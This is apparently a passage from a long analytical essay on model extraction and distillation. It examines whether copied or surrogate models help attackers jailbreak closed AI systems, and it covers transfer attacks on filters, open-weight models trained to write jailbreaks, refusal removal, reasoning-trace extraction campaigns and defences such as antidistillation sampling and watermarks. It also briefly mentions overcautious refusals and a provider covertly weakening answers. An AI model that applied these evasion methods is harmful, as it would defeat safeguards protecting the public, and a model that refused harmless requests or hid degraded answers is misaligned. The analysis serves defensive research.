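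Information about the particular target therefore added 38 percentage points, more than most copies of chatbots had. That information came from live feedback, though, and nobody tested a copied filter. The 33 percent may also be too high for commercial services, whose filters are likely to be larger and better trained. But the researchers let their filters block up to 15 percent of harmless requests, which favoured the defender.

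The full paper on the attack, *STACK* (2025), recommends that providers fine-tune their filters on private data or build them from an unpublished model, so that attacks prepared on public models are less likely to transfer. It also found that the existing public guards were easy to defeat. A guard that almost any jailbreak can pass is of little use to an attacker choosing which jailbreak to send. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten public guards and reports a gap of 57.2 percentage points, which may mean that high benchmark scores reflect overfitting to public test prompts.

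### Classifiers trained on data that outsiders lack

A bank's fraud detector is even harder to replace with a public model. An attacker can at least guess a weapons filter's rules, because chemistry textbooks and lists of restricted substances are public. A fraud detector is trained on data from the bank's own customers and its past investigations, and it may have no written rules that would let an outsider reproduce its decisions. Extraction can supply those decisions as labels, much as it did for Papernot and colleagues in 2016. But Shafran and colleagues' results suggest that the attacker would also need realistic transactions to label, so a copy would be hardest to make where it would be most useful.

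### Refusals inside the stolen model

Anyone who has a model's weights can study its refusal training more easily than a separate filter, because the weights contain the safeguard. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, suspected that a model's refusals are determined before its final layers. For each of five open-weight models, they added a simple classifier to the early layers and trained it to predict whether the full model would refuse a prompt. Using only a fifth of the layers, the classifiers scored above 80 percent on F1, which penalizes both missed refusals and false alarms.

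The researchers then used these partial models as surrogates for the full ones. Prompts made on half of Llama 2's layers got the full model to comply 70 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the same search was run directly on the full model. The partial model probably worked better because the search on it only had to change a yes-or-no prediction, while the direct search had to produce one particular opening. Yang and colleagues' attack had also improved when they stopped forcing an exact opening.

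Llama 2 was a favourable case, because direct attacks on two of the other models already succeeded at least 91 percent of the time on the same requests. The study also counted any compliant reply as a success without checking whether it was harmful. All the models had fewer than 9 billion parameters.

This attack's surrogate consists of the target's own layers, so the result concerns the theft of weights, not extraction through queries. Even a thief who can run the stolen model privately might have little use for the attack, since they can train away the model's refusals and have no external filter to pass.

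### How quickly a copied filter goes out of date

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, report that outsiders can imitate the filters of deployed chatbots by querying them. One objection is that the provider can retrain the filter, leaving the attacker with a copy of the old one.

Anthropic has shown that it can train a new safeguard quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 past its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded on 12 June with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

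An attacker can retrain too. Suppose the provider replaces its filter every $T$ weeks, the attacker needs $c$ weeks to make each new copy, with $c$ no greater than $T$, and an outdated copy keeps a fraction $r$ of its value. On average, the attacker keeps this share of the copy's full value:

$$1-(1-r)\frac{c}{T}$$

If the provider retrains its filter every three weeks, the attacker needs one week to copy it, and an old copy is half as useful as a new one, the attacker keeps five sixths of the advantage. If copying takes the full three weeks and an old copy is useless, the attacker gains nothing. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that retraining protects the provider only if copying is slow or the new filter differs greatly from the old one.

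The usefulness of an outdated copy also depends on whether the update tightened or loosened the filter. After the June update, a copy of the old filter would have wrongly predicted that the reported technique still worked. The August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards mostly loosened them. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless questions, retrained the classifier, and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. A copy of the old biology filter would have been too strict, so most prompts that passed it would probably have passed the new one too.

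A strict filter can make a copy of it less useful to an attacker. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A prompt that barely passes such a filter may therefore get help only with something of little danger. To get the help the filter is meant to prevent, the attacker needs a prompt that the filter badly misclassifies, and a rough copy may not reproduce those errors.

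### Whether a filter should need secrecy

In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this principle to AI and warns against treating secrecy as the main protection rather than one measure among many. By this standard, a filter that would fail if someone copied it is not a good safeguard.

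Sharma and colleagues told testers how their constitutional classifiers were designed, apart from some details, and the testers found no universal jailbreak. This was a weak test because the testers had neither those details nor the classifiers' weights. PubDef, a defence for image classifiers, withstood many attacks built on public models but failed completely against attackers who had its weights. A text filter might fail in the same way.

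Kerckhoffs did allow one secret, the key, but a filter's weights are not equivalent to a key. An approximate copy of a filter may be good enough for an attacker to practise on, whereas a nearly correct key to a good cipher is useless. Each verdict the attacker sees can also improve the copy. A provider can replace the weights, as it would a key, but doing so takes weeks of work.

Secrecy still makes attackers do more of their work where the provider can see it. Testers of Cunningham and colleagues' final system made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the provider had banned each account after 100 attempts, the testers would have needed nearly 2,000 accounts. A skilled attacker might need far fewer, since the successful attack took 30 hours to find. An attacker with an accurate copy of the filter would make most of the failed attempts on their own computer.

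Anthropic's own testing suggests that uninterrupted practice can be valuable. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks as well as all the participants in its reward programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October with an automated system, which it had compared with reward-programme attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. An outsider with a close copy could also run automated searches, although a provider that does so first can fix some of the weaknesses before anyone else finds them.

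Providers can also conceal which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues say that this information was critical to their 71 percent success rate, and they recommend giving every refusal the same format and response time. Hiding that a safeguard has acted at all is harder to justify. Anthropic originally had Fable 5 give weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. It made the safeguard visible after researchers objected, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, and WinBuzzer (2026) noted that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

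## Attacks and misuse that need no surrogate

Extraction resistance can protect a model's safeguards only if attackers benefit from having a stand-in for that model. But attackers can also use an open-weight model in ways that don't require it to resemble the target, and these are often easier.

### Three uses of an open-weight model

Suppose someone wants help writing malware and a closed chatbot refuses. They could download an open-weight model and test jailbreaks on it as a surrogate. They could instead have the downloaded model write the jailbreaks, send each one to the chatbot, and give the model the replies so it can improve the next prompt. Or they could ignore the chatbot and ask the downloaded model for the malware.

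These uses require different qualities in a model. A surrogate should react to prompts as the target does, a prompt writer should be persuasive and inventive, and a replacement has to be good at the harmful task, in this case programming. Extraction makes a model more like the target, which directly helps only the attacker who wants a surrogate.

An open-weight model can help an attacker prepare, but it can't replace the target when the attacker wants something only the target has. Someone who hides instructions in a web page to make a company's AI agent leak customer records needs that particular agent to follow them, because it has access to the records. Similarly, a fraudster has to get past the bank's own detector.

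### Open-weight models as writers of jailbreaks

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues measured how well open-weight models write jailbreaks (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025). They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 22 attackers from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families and 29 targets that included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Chatbots usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse.

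The attackers used four published methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. During an attack, the attacking model received its earlier prompts, the target's replies and a score for each reply. A request counted as a success if any attempt drew a harmful answer, and the researchers reported the success rate of the best method for each pair of attacker and target. These rates therefore apply to an attacker who can keep trying without being blocked.

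More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Success declined gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62 percent, and fell quickly once the target scored higher.

Panfilov and colleagues modelled this with a curve. If $a$ is the attacker's exam score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, the median curve is

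$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success}) = 1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big] - 0.79, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table applies the formula to a target that scores 85 percent. These are predictions from the curve, not measurements.

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 62% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 85% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |

All the closed reasoning models were more capable than any of the attackers. A curve fitted only to Qwen 2.5 targets closely predicted the results on the Google and OpenAI models. Where the capability gaps between attacker and target were widest, no attacker succeeded on more than 20 percent of requests.

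Panfilov and colleagues infer that stronger open-weight models will put existing systems at greater risk, and recommend that providers retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. In the table, the predicted failure rate of an unchanged target rises tenfold as better attackers become available. If open and closed models keep the same distance on this scale, the newest closed model should be about as hard to jailbreak as its predecessors were when they were new, while older models still in service become easier. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't improve in this way, so the researchers expect them to become less effective against new models.

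A target's resistance to attack depends on more than its capability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. The researchers suggest that the three Llama 2 models were overcautious, since they sometimes refused harmless requests, and that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had apparently gone through adversarial training. Later Llama models were again about as resistant as their scores predicted.

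The attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which may mean that persuasiveness matters more than technical knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others. The study also found that using a better model to score the target's replies made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted, so attackers can use one downloaded model to both write the prompts and score the replies, without an expensive closed model.

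The strongest attacker in the study is weak by the standards of late 2026, and the targets date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models. A model trained specifically to write jailbreaks could also do better than expected from its exam score, though the researchers note that such models have often transferred poorly to newer targets.

Direct querying has also succeeded against strong safeguards, so an attacker can get past a closed model's safeguards without a surrogate. A surrogate does, however, let the attacker make failed attempts that the provider never sees. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who succeeded on the last attempt would already have sent the provider 24 failed attempts.

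### Open-weight models in place of the target

Someone who only wants harmful help can use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from all 22 of their attacker models as a preliminary step, and the models kept their general abilities.

Researchers have tried to build models that keep refusing harmful requests even after an attacker retrains them. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tested such defences against two simpler attacks that require very little computing. On three standard collections of harmful requests, the attacks raised the success rate from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent.

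Even a defence that works 84 percent of the time may not protect much, because someone running the model privately can keep trying. But a defence that consistently blocks certain subjects could withstand repeated attempts. Harmful answers may also be of poor quality, particularly from a small model.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

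Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has accused it of distilling Claude. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with earlier open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that safeguards hardly interfered with the hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again until it agreed.

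### How far open-weight models lag behind

A replacement also has to be capable enough for the harm in question. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, dated 3 December. It counts how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

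Most other estimates from 2026 are longer, partly because they measure different abilities. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. It kept up with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

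The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing the length of tasks each could complete, and found that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model.

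| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking, long attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
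| Raschka | December | General | 93 days |

The gap may be wider than public scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Raschka's scores, the 93-day gap would become about six months. But some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

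AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July 2026. It cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier. Some of this catching up may come from training on closed models' outputs.

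Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable on the long attacks, but that may not matter to someone who can afford many attempts.

### What attackers have been using

Hackers already use open-weight models in attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an account that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November. Three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software, originally made for authorised security testing, that directs an AI model through an attack. They ran it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access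 to models that companies provide as a service.

These attacks exploited known weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also wrote that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An attacker who needs only greater speed, lower cost and more persistence has little reason to extract a frontier model.

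CyberScoop also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. Loui said the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's were easy to overcome, and that at worst an attacker could start a new session and try again. In one case, an attacker targeted a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave a model only rudimentary instructions. The model found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

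The trade in resold access suggests that some attackers still prefer models they can't download, or find it easier to pay for a service than to run a model. The NCSC doesn't say how many attacks used each kind of model. Resale may also weaken account monitoring, because banning a reseller's account doesn't identify the customer, who can go to another seller. But the closed model's refusals and external classifiers still apply, so a customer with a harmful request may still need a jailbreak.

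The NCSC and CrowdStrike can report only the attacks that someone notices. The officials said fast, large-scale attacks make a lot of "noise" that defenders can track. A careful attacker who had jailbroken a leading closed model might not show up in these reports.

### When a copy or a safeguard makes a difference

The capability gap determines how much either a copy or a safeguard can change what attackers achieve. Suppose open models can do a share $o$ of the harmful tasks that an attacker wants done, and closed models can do those and more, for a total share $c$. The attacker uses an open model wherever it is good enough. For the remaining tasks, they have to get past the closed model's safeguards, which they manage with chance $S$. They then accomplish

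$$o + (c-o)\,S$$

A copy that raises $S$ by its marginal value $V$ adds only $(c-o)V$ to the share of tasks that the attacker accomplishes. In the earlier worked example, a copy raised the attacker's chance from 0.29 to 0.69, so $V$ was 0.40. If closed models can do all of the tasks and open models can do 90 percent of them, the copy adds 0.04 to that share. If open models can do none of them, it adds the full 0.40.

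The same reasoning applies to safeguards. If open models can do none of the tasks, perfect extraction resistance would reduce this attacker's success from 0.69 to 0.29, while perfect safeguards would reduce it to zero. If open models can do everything closed models can, neither would make a difference. The formula leaves out attackers who want to mislead the target itself, since they can't use a different model instead.

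Open models are already capable enough for some attacks, such as those on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes before it ships them to users, and an attacker can work out from a fix which weakness it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The resulting attacks could let a malicious website read files on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords.

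For this harm, $c-o$ is close to zero because the attacker already has a model that can do the work, though a jailbroken closed model might do it faster. Even if every closed provider made its safeguards unbreakable and its models impossible to copy, the attack would still cost about $1,000. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, but no AI provider controls that delay.

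KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". AISI had said in July that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, so a real company's network might be harder to break into.

Open models probably can't do this yet, though the evidence is indirect. As of July, the most capable models in AISI's hacking tests had always been closed, and GLM-5.2 had stalled a third of the way through an easier network. So $o$ is close to zero for this harm, and the attacker's success depends almost entirely on $S$. The closed provider's refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring matter most, and a surrogate or copy matters to the extent that it helps an attacker defeat them.

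If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one of them could match this result by the middle of 2027. Attackers could then download a model capable of the same attack, so companies would have to rely on their own network defences. The NCSC already advises IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies.

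## What anti-extraction measures protect

In 2026 the providers of closed models built many new defences against extraction, mostly to stop rival laboratories from training a student model that can do the teacher's work. A jailbreaker only needs a surrogate that reacts to prompts as the target does, even if it is much worse at everything else. A defence that hinders rivals may therefore still leave jailbreakers with all the data they need.

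### Checking accounts and tracing campaigns

The simplest defence is to control who can send queries. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories have used proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic can require users it suspects to verify their identity, and bans those who don't.

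Banning accounts one at a time does little against a network of this size. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Providers therefore look for signs that many accounts belong to one campaign, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing or thousands of variations on the same prompt, and act against the whole group. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in this way, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

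These checks can hinder anyone who needs a lot of answers, for any purpose. But someone building a surrogate may need few accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. At that rate, a single account would produce the 52,000 exchanges in Angell and colleagues' surrogate experiment in about two months, with no links to other accounts for a detection system to find.

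Account checks also protect people who have no stake in how well a model resists copying. According to Anthropic, the proxy services often run on API keys stolen from legitimate customers, and some save and sell their users' conversations.

### Hiding the reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is valuable for training another model because it contains the steps that lead to the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the extraction of traces among the most urgent kinds of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now show users a summary and hide the full trace.

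Both companies trained students on full traces and on summaries to see how much this withholds. The table gives the students' scores in percent.

| Teacher | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 71.8 | 80.4 |
| OpenAI's Astra class | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI's Astra class | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, and the other two tests measure cybersecurity skills. The Claude figures appear in Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's October announcement. According to 日本時事新聞, both students in the OpenAI experiment started from the same model and learned from the teacher's work on programming and defensive security. They then had a little reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

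Summaries are clearly worse training material in these tests, but they are still useful. A student that fixes 71.8 percent of the bugs can still program well. The comparisons don't show how much of that ability came from Claude, because both students in each comparison had a teacher.

OpenAI's results also depended on how long the students could reason. The scores in the table are for the largest allowance, about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the other student, at 18.0 percent against 13.6. At the largest allowance, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the students on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8 but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8.

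After providers hid the reasoning traces, distillers tried to recover them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, counting attempts whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI concluded that people connected with Moonshot were at the centre of the operation. Anthropic reports similar attempts on Claude by Moonshot and DeepSeek.

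Both companies responded by tying each trace to the conversation that produced it. New API accounts can no longer edit the messages that precede the reasoning of Anthropic's newest models, and GPT-6.2 discards its later reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. Both companies also trained classifiers to recognise extraction attempts. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages and catches, for example, requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. OpenAI screens requests and replies, including data the model passes to outside tools, and also trains the model itself to refuse.

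Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes Anthropic as referring to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which does not include ordinary answers. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞, whereas distillers have reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms as well. It also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic doesn't notice.

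OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports a test in which six AI models tried to extract protected reasoning, changing their approach as the target responded. The attacking models had only the information available to an outside user. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Reasoning that the attack sought | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
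|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| From the current question | 22.9 | 0.9 |

The model and the defences both changed between the two columns, so the improvement can't be credited to the defences alone. The improvement is still large. If attempts were independent, an attacker who had needed about two tries to get a trace from an earlier question would now need about 500.

However, a low average success rate can include a technique that works every time. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. If 0.2 percent of 12,000 techniques worked reliably, the search would find 24. Their usefulness to the attacker would then depend on how quickly the provider found and blocked them.

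None of this would have hindered Angell and colleagues. Their teachers were ordinary chat models with no hidden reasoning, and they trained the students on finished answers, which a provider has to give its customers. Hiding the traces could still make a surrogate for a reasoning model less accurate. The reasoning that determines whether the model refuses may be in its trace, and a student trained only on the final answers might not reliably predict how the model responds to borderline prompts. This is a conjecture, which an experiment with a reasoning model as the teacher could test.

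### Spoiling or marking the answers

A provider can also make its outputs worse for training without making them much worse to read. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing how the teacher chooses its words. A language model normally picks each token at random, with better odds for likelier tokens. The method shifts the odds towards tokens that would harm a student, as estimated on a stand-in student that the provider controls. In simplified form, the teacher picks token $x$ with a probability proportional to

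$$p(x)\,e^{\lambda h(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the token's usual probability, $h(x)$ is how much training on it would worsen the stand-in's performance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and $\lambda h$ is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The teacher now picks the more harmful one 73 percent of the time instead of 50.

In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the speaker described a setting in which the teacher still answered 80 percent of problems correctly, while the student's accuracy dropped from 62 percent to about 45 percent. Most of the altered reasoning looked sensible, but there were oddities, such as programming code in a school mathematics problem. The speaker expected that distillers could get around the method, for instance by filtering the data.

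*The Distillation Game* supports that expectation. It tested defences of this kind against students that adapt to them, and these students recovered substantially more ability than tests on passive students had suggested. It concludes that strong distillation remains hard to stop.

Altering a model's outputs might hinder someone building a surrogate less than someone building a rival product. The changes are meant to make models trained on those outputs bad at the task, but a surrogate can be bad at the task and still be useful for developing attacks. The substitutes in Papernot and colleagues' 2016 experiments were bad at reading digits, yet the attacks they produced transferred well. Altering responses only for suspected users could hinder a surrogate-builder more, because the copy would be trained on answers that other users don't get. If those answers also differed in what they refused,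 jailbreaks that worked on the copy might fail on the real service. US security agencies recommend altering responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Watermarks leave the answers usable but make them traceable. In a common design, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. If ordinary text contains a share $\gamma$ of favoured tokens, then finding $g$ of them among $n$ tokens gives the score

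$$z = \frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma$ at one half, a text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 favoured tokens. Finding 560 gives a score of 3.8, and a score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. A student trained on enough watermarked text can pick up the same preference, and the teacher's owner can then look for it in the student's answers.

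A watermark provides evidence of copying after the fact. That could matter to a company that sells or publishes a student model and might face a lawsuit or sanctions. A jailbreaker who keeps a surrogate on their own computer never has to show anyone its answers. Watermarks aren't among the defences Anthropic listed in September.

### How much data a surrogate needs

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February involved over 16 million exchanges, about 300 times the 52,000 in Angell and colleagues' experiment. Even if Anthropic's new defences had applied to every exchange in those campaigns, not only to reasoning tokens, and had cut the total by 99 percent, 160,000 exchanges would have remained, three times what the experiment used. Mu and colleagues made their copies with 20,000 answers or fewer. A defence can therefore leave a laboratory with too little data for its training plan but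 enough for a surrogate.

This is an inference from experiments with small open teachers. A frontier model's refusals may depend on finer distinctions, which would take many more examples to imitate. Mu and colleagues copied closed models, but only older or smaller ones, and some of the copies were useless for preparing suffixes.

Small campaigns can also be detected. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges in the February total, and Anthropic caught it because the accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google detected a campaign of just over 100,000 requests to Gemini. The burst of requests that OpenAI recorded in July was even smaller than the surrogate experiment, but its operators were asking for hidden reasoning.

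Providers can detect an extraction campaign by signs other than its volume. Angell and colleagues, for example, used a public set of instructions, which a provider could recognise. To test whether it would notice someone building a surrogate, a provider could have a trusted team repeat the experiment through ordinary accounts on its own service. If the monitoring staff didn't notice, the provider would know that its defences against distillation don't cover surrogate-building.

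### Three interests

The argument that extraction resistance mainly protects revenue depends on the premise that extraction harms safety only by helping people attack the original model. But extraction can also spread dangerous capabilities to models that lack safeguards. Preventing that is a separate interest from protecting the original model's commercial value or its safeguards.

The companies emphasise the third. In its February statement, Anthropic warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that publishing their weights would multiply the risk. In October, the first of the two reasons Anthropic gave was again that laboratories had released distilled models without proportionate safeguards. OpenAI opened its November publication with a section on why distillation is a safety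 issue.

AI developers also give commercial and political reasons for resisting extraction. In a February memo to US lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, as Computer Weekly reported. Google calls distillation of its models intellectual property theft. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines American chip export controls by helping Chinese laboratories catch up with less computing power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also discusses distillation, along with chip smuggling and industrial espionage, as a way to close the gap.

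Researchers have made a security argument based on surrogate attacks since 2016, but the companies don't use it to justify these defences. Neither Anthropic's February statement nor the distillation section of its September report mentions anyone preparing jailbreaks for Claude on a model distilled from it, and 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's reasons doesn't mention surrogate attacks either. The companies may have private evidence of such attacks, or may not want to advertise the idea.

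Anthropic makes a stronger claim about the spread of capabilities. In its September report, it says its own research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". Anthropic's explanation is that distillation transfers general reasoning, which a model then applies to everything else it knows. A model trained on biology textbooks could therefore become better at dangerous biology by learning to reason like Claude, even if none of the Claude outputs it was trained on discussed the subject.

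The report gives no figures for this finding. OpenAI's experiment offers some support, since its teacher worked only on programming and defensive security, yet learning from full traces made the student better at exploiting software at the largest allowance. But defending and attacking software are closely related skills, so the experiment is weak evidence that dangerous biology skills would carry over from unrelated material such as spreadsheets and travel plans.

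If Anthropic is even partly right, the premise is false. A distilled model can do harm through its own answers, whether or not anyone uses it to attack the teacher. In the earlier formula for what an attacker can accomplish, extraction would raise $o$, the share of harmful tasks that open models can do, and better safeguards on the closed model can't lower $o$.

Extraction resistance could at most slow this process, because the laboratories accused of distillation also make progress by other means. Suppose, for illustration, that open models are six months behind closed ones with distillation and would be nine months behind without it. Perfect resistance would then give defenders three more months to fix software, screen orders for dangerous biological material or build other protections, and the size of the benefit would depend on how they used that time.

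### The case that the concern is commercial or overstated

Some critics object that the companies are condemning a practice that they and everyone else rely on. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that distillation is standard in the industry and that distilling from closed APIs has long been a grey area. Its writer works on Olmo, the research institute Ai2's open models, which were partly distilled from closed models. The article also says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were distilled largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has distilled OpenAI's models. *distilling the arguments down* compares the companies' complaint with that of authors and publishers whose work the companies used without permission to train their models.

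The comparison with authors may be fair, but a model can be dangerous regardless of who has the better claim to its training data. The point about standard practice is a stronger objection. If the danger is a capable model without safeguards, a student model trained with the teacher's permission is just as dangerous as one trained without it. A company concerned only with safety would look at what the student can do and how its developer protects it.

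OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, prohibit using its models or their outputs to build an AI system that would replace OpenAI's own. The ban covers using them to write training tasks, grade answers or select data, even on someone else's behalf. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban depends on the purpose of the new system, not the strength of its safeguards. This makes it a commercial rule, although it may also prevent some unsafe models from being built.

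Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens, Wallstreetcn reports. It also acknowledges that companies in the industry often have an incentive to do nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. But the lost revenue doesn't show what Anthropic's motive is, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead might make the same sacrifice.

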